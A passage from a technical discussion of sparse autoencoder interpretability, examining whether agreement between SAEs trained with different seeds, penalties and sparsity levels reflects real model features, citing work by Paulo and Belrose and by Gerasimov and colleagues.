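| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds agree more when they use an L1 penalty and when fewer latents are active. Selecting a dictionary by seed agreement alone would therefore favor the L1 design, even though the L1 penalty shrinks activation strengths in every run. Among TopK SAEs, it would favor the lowest L0, although too low an L0 encourages SAEs to mix correlated features. The same correlations could lead every run to learn the same mixtures.

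An SAE can have stable latents and still reconstruct activations well. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several runs, started a new SAE from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Further training made some of its latents less repeatable, which suggests that a direction can help reconstruction without being easy to reproduce.

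A shared seed can have a similar effect to a shared penalty. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They suspect this partly explains why an earlier study was able to match latents between neighboring layers.

Comparing an L1 SAE with a TopK SAE removes some shared causes of error, but both designs reward absorption. SAEs trained on the same text can also share that text's peculiarities. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights to test whether agreement between seeds reflects anything the model learned. Few latents reappeared between seeds, although automatic descriptions could still score highly. Agreement on the trained model therefore depends on structure the model learned, but an SAE can still divide that structure incorrectly in the same way in every run.
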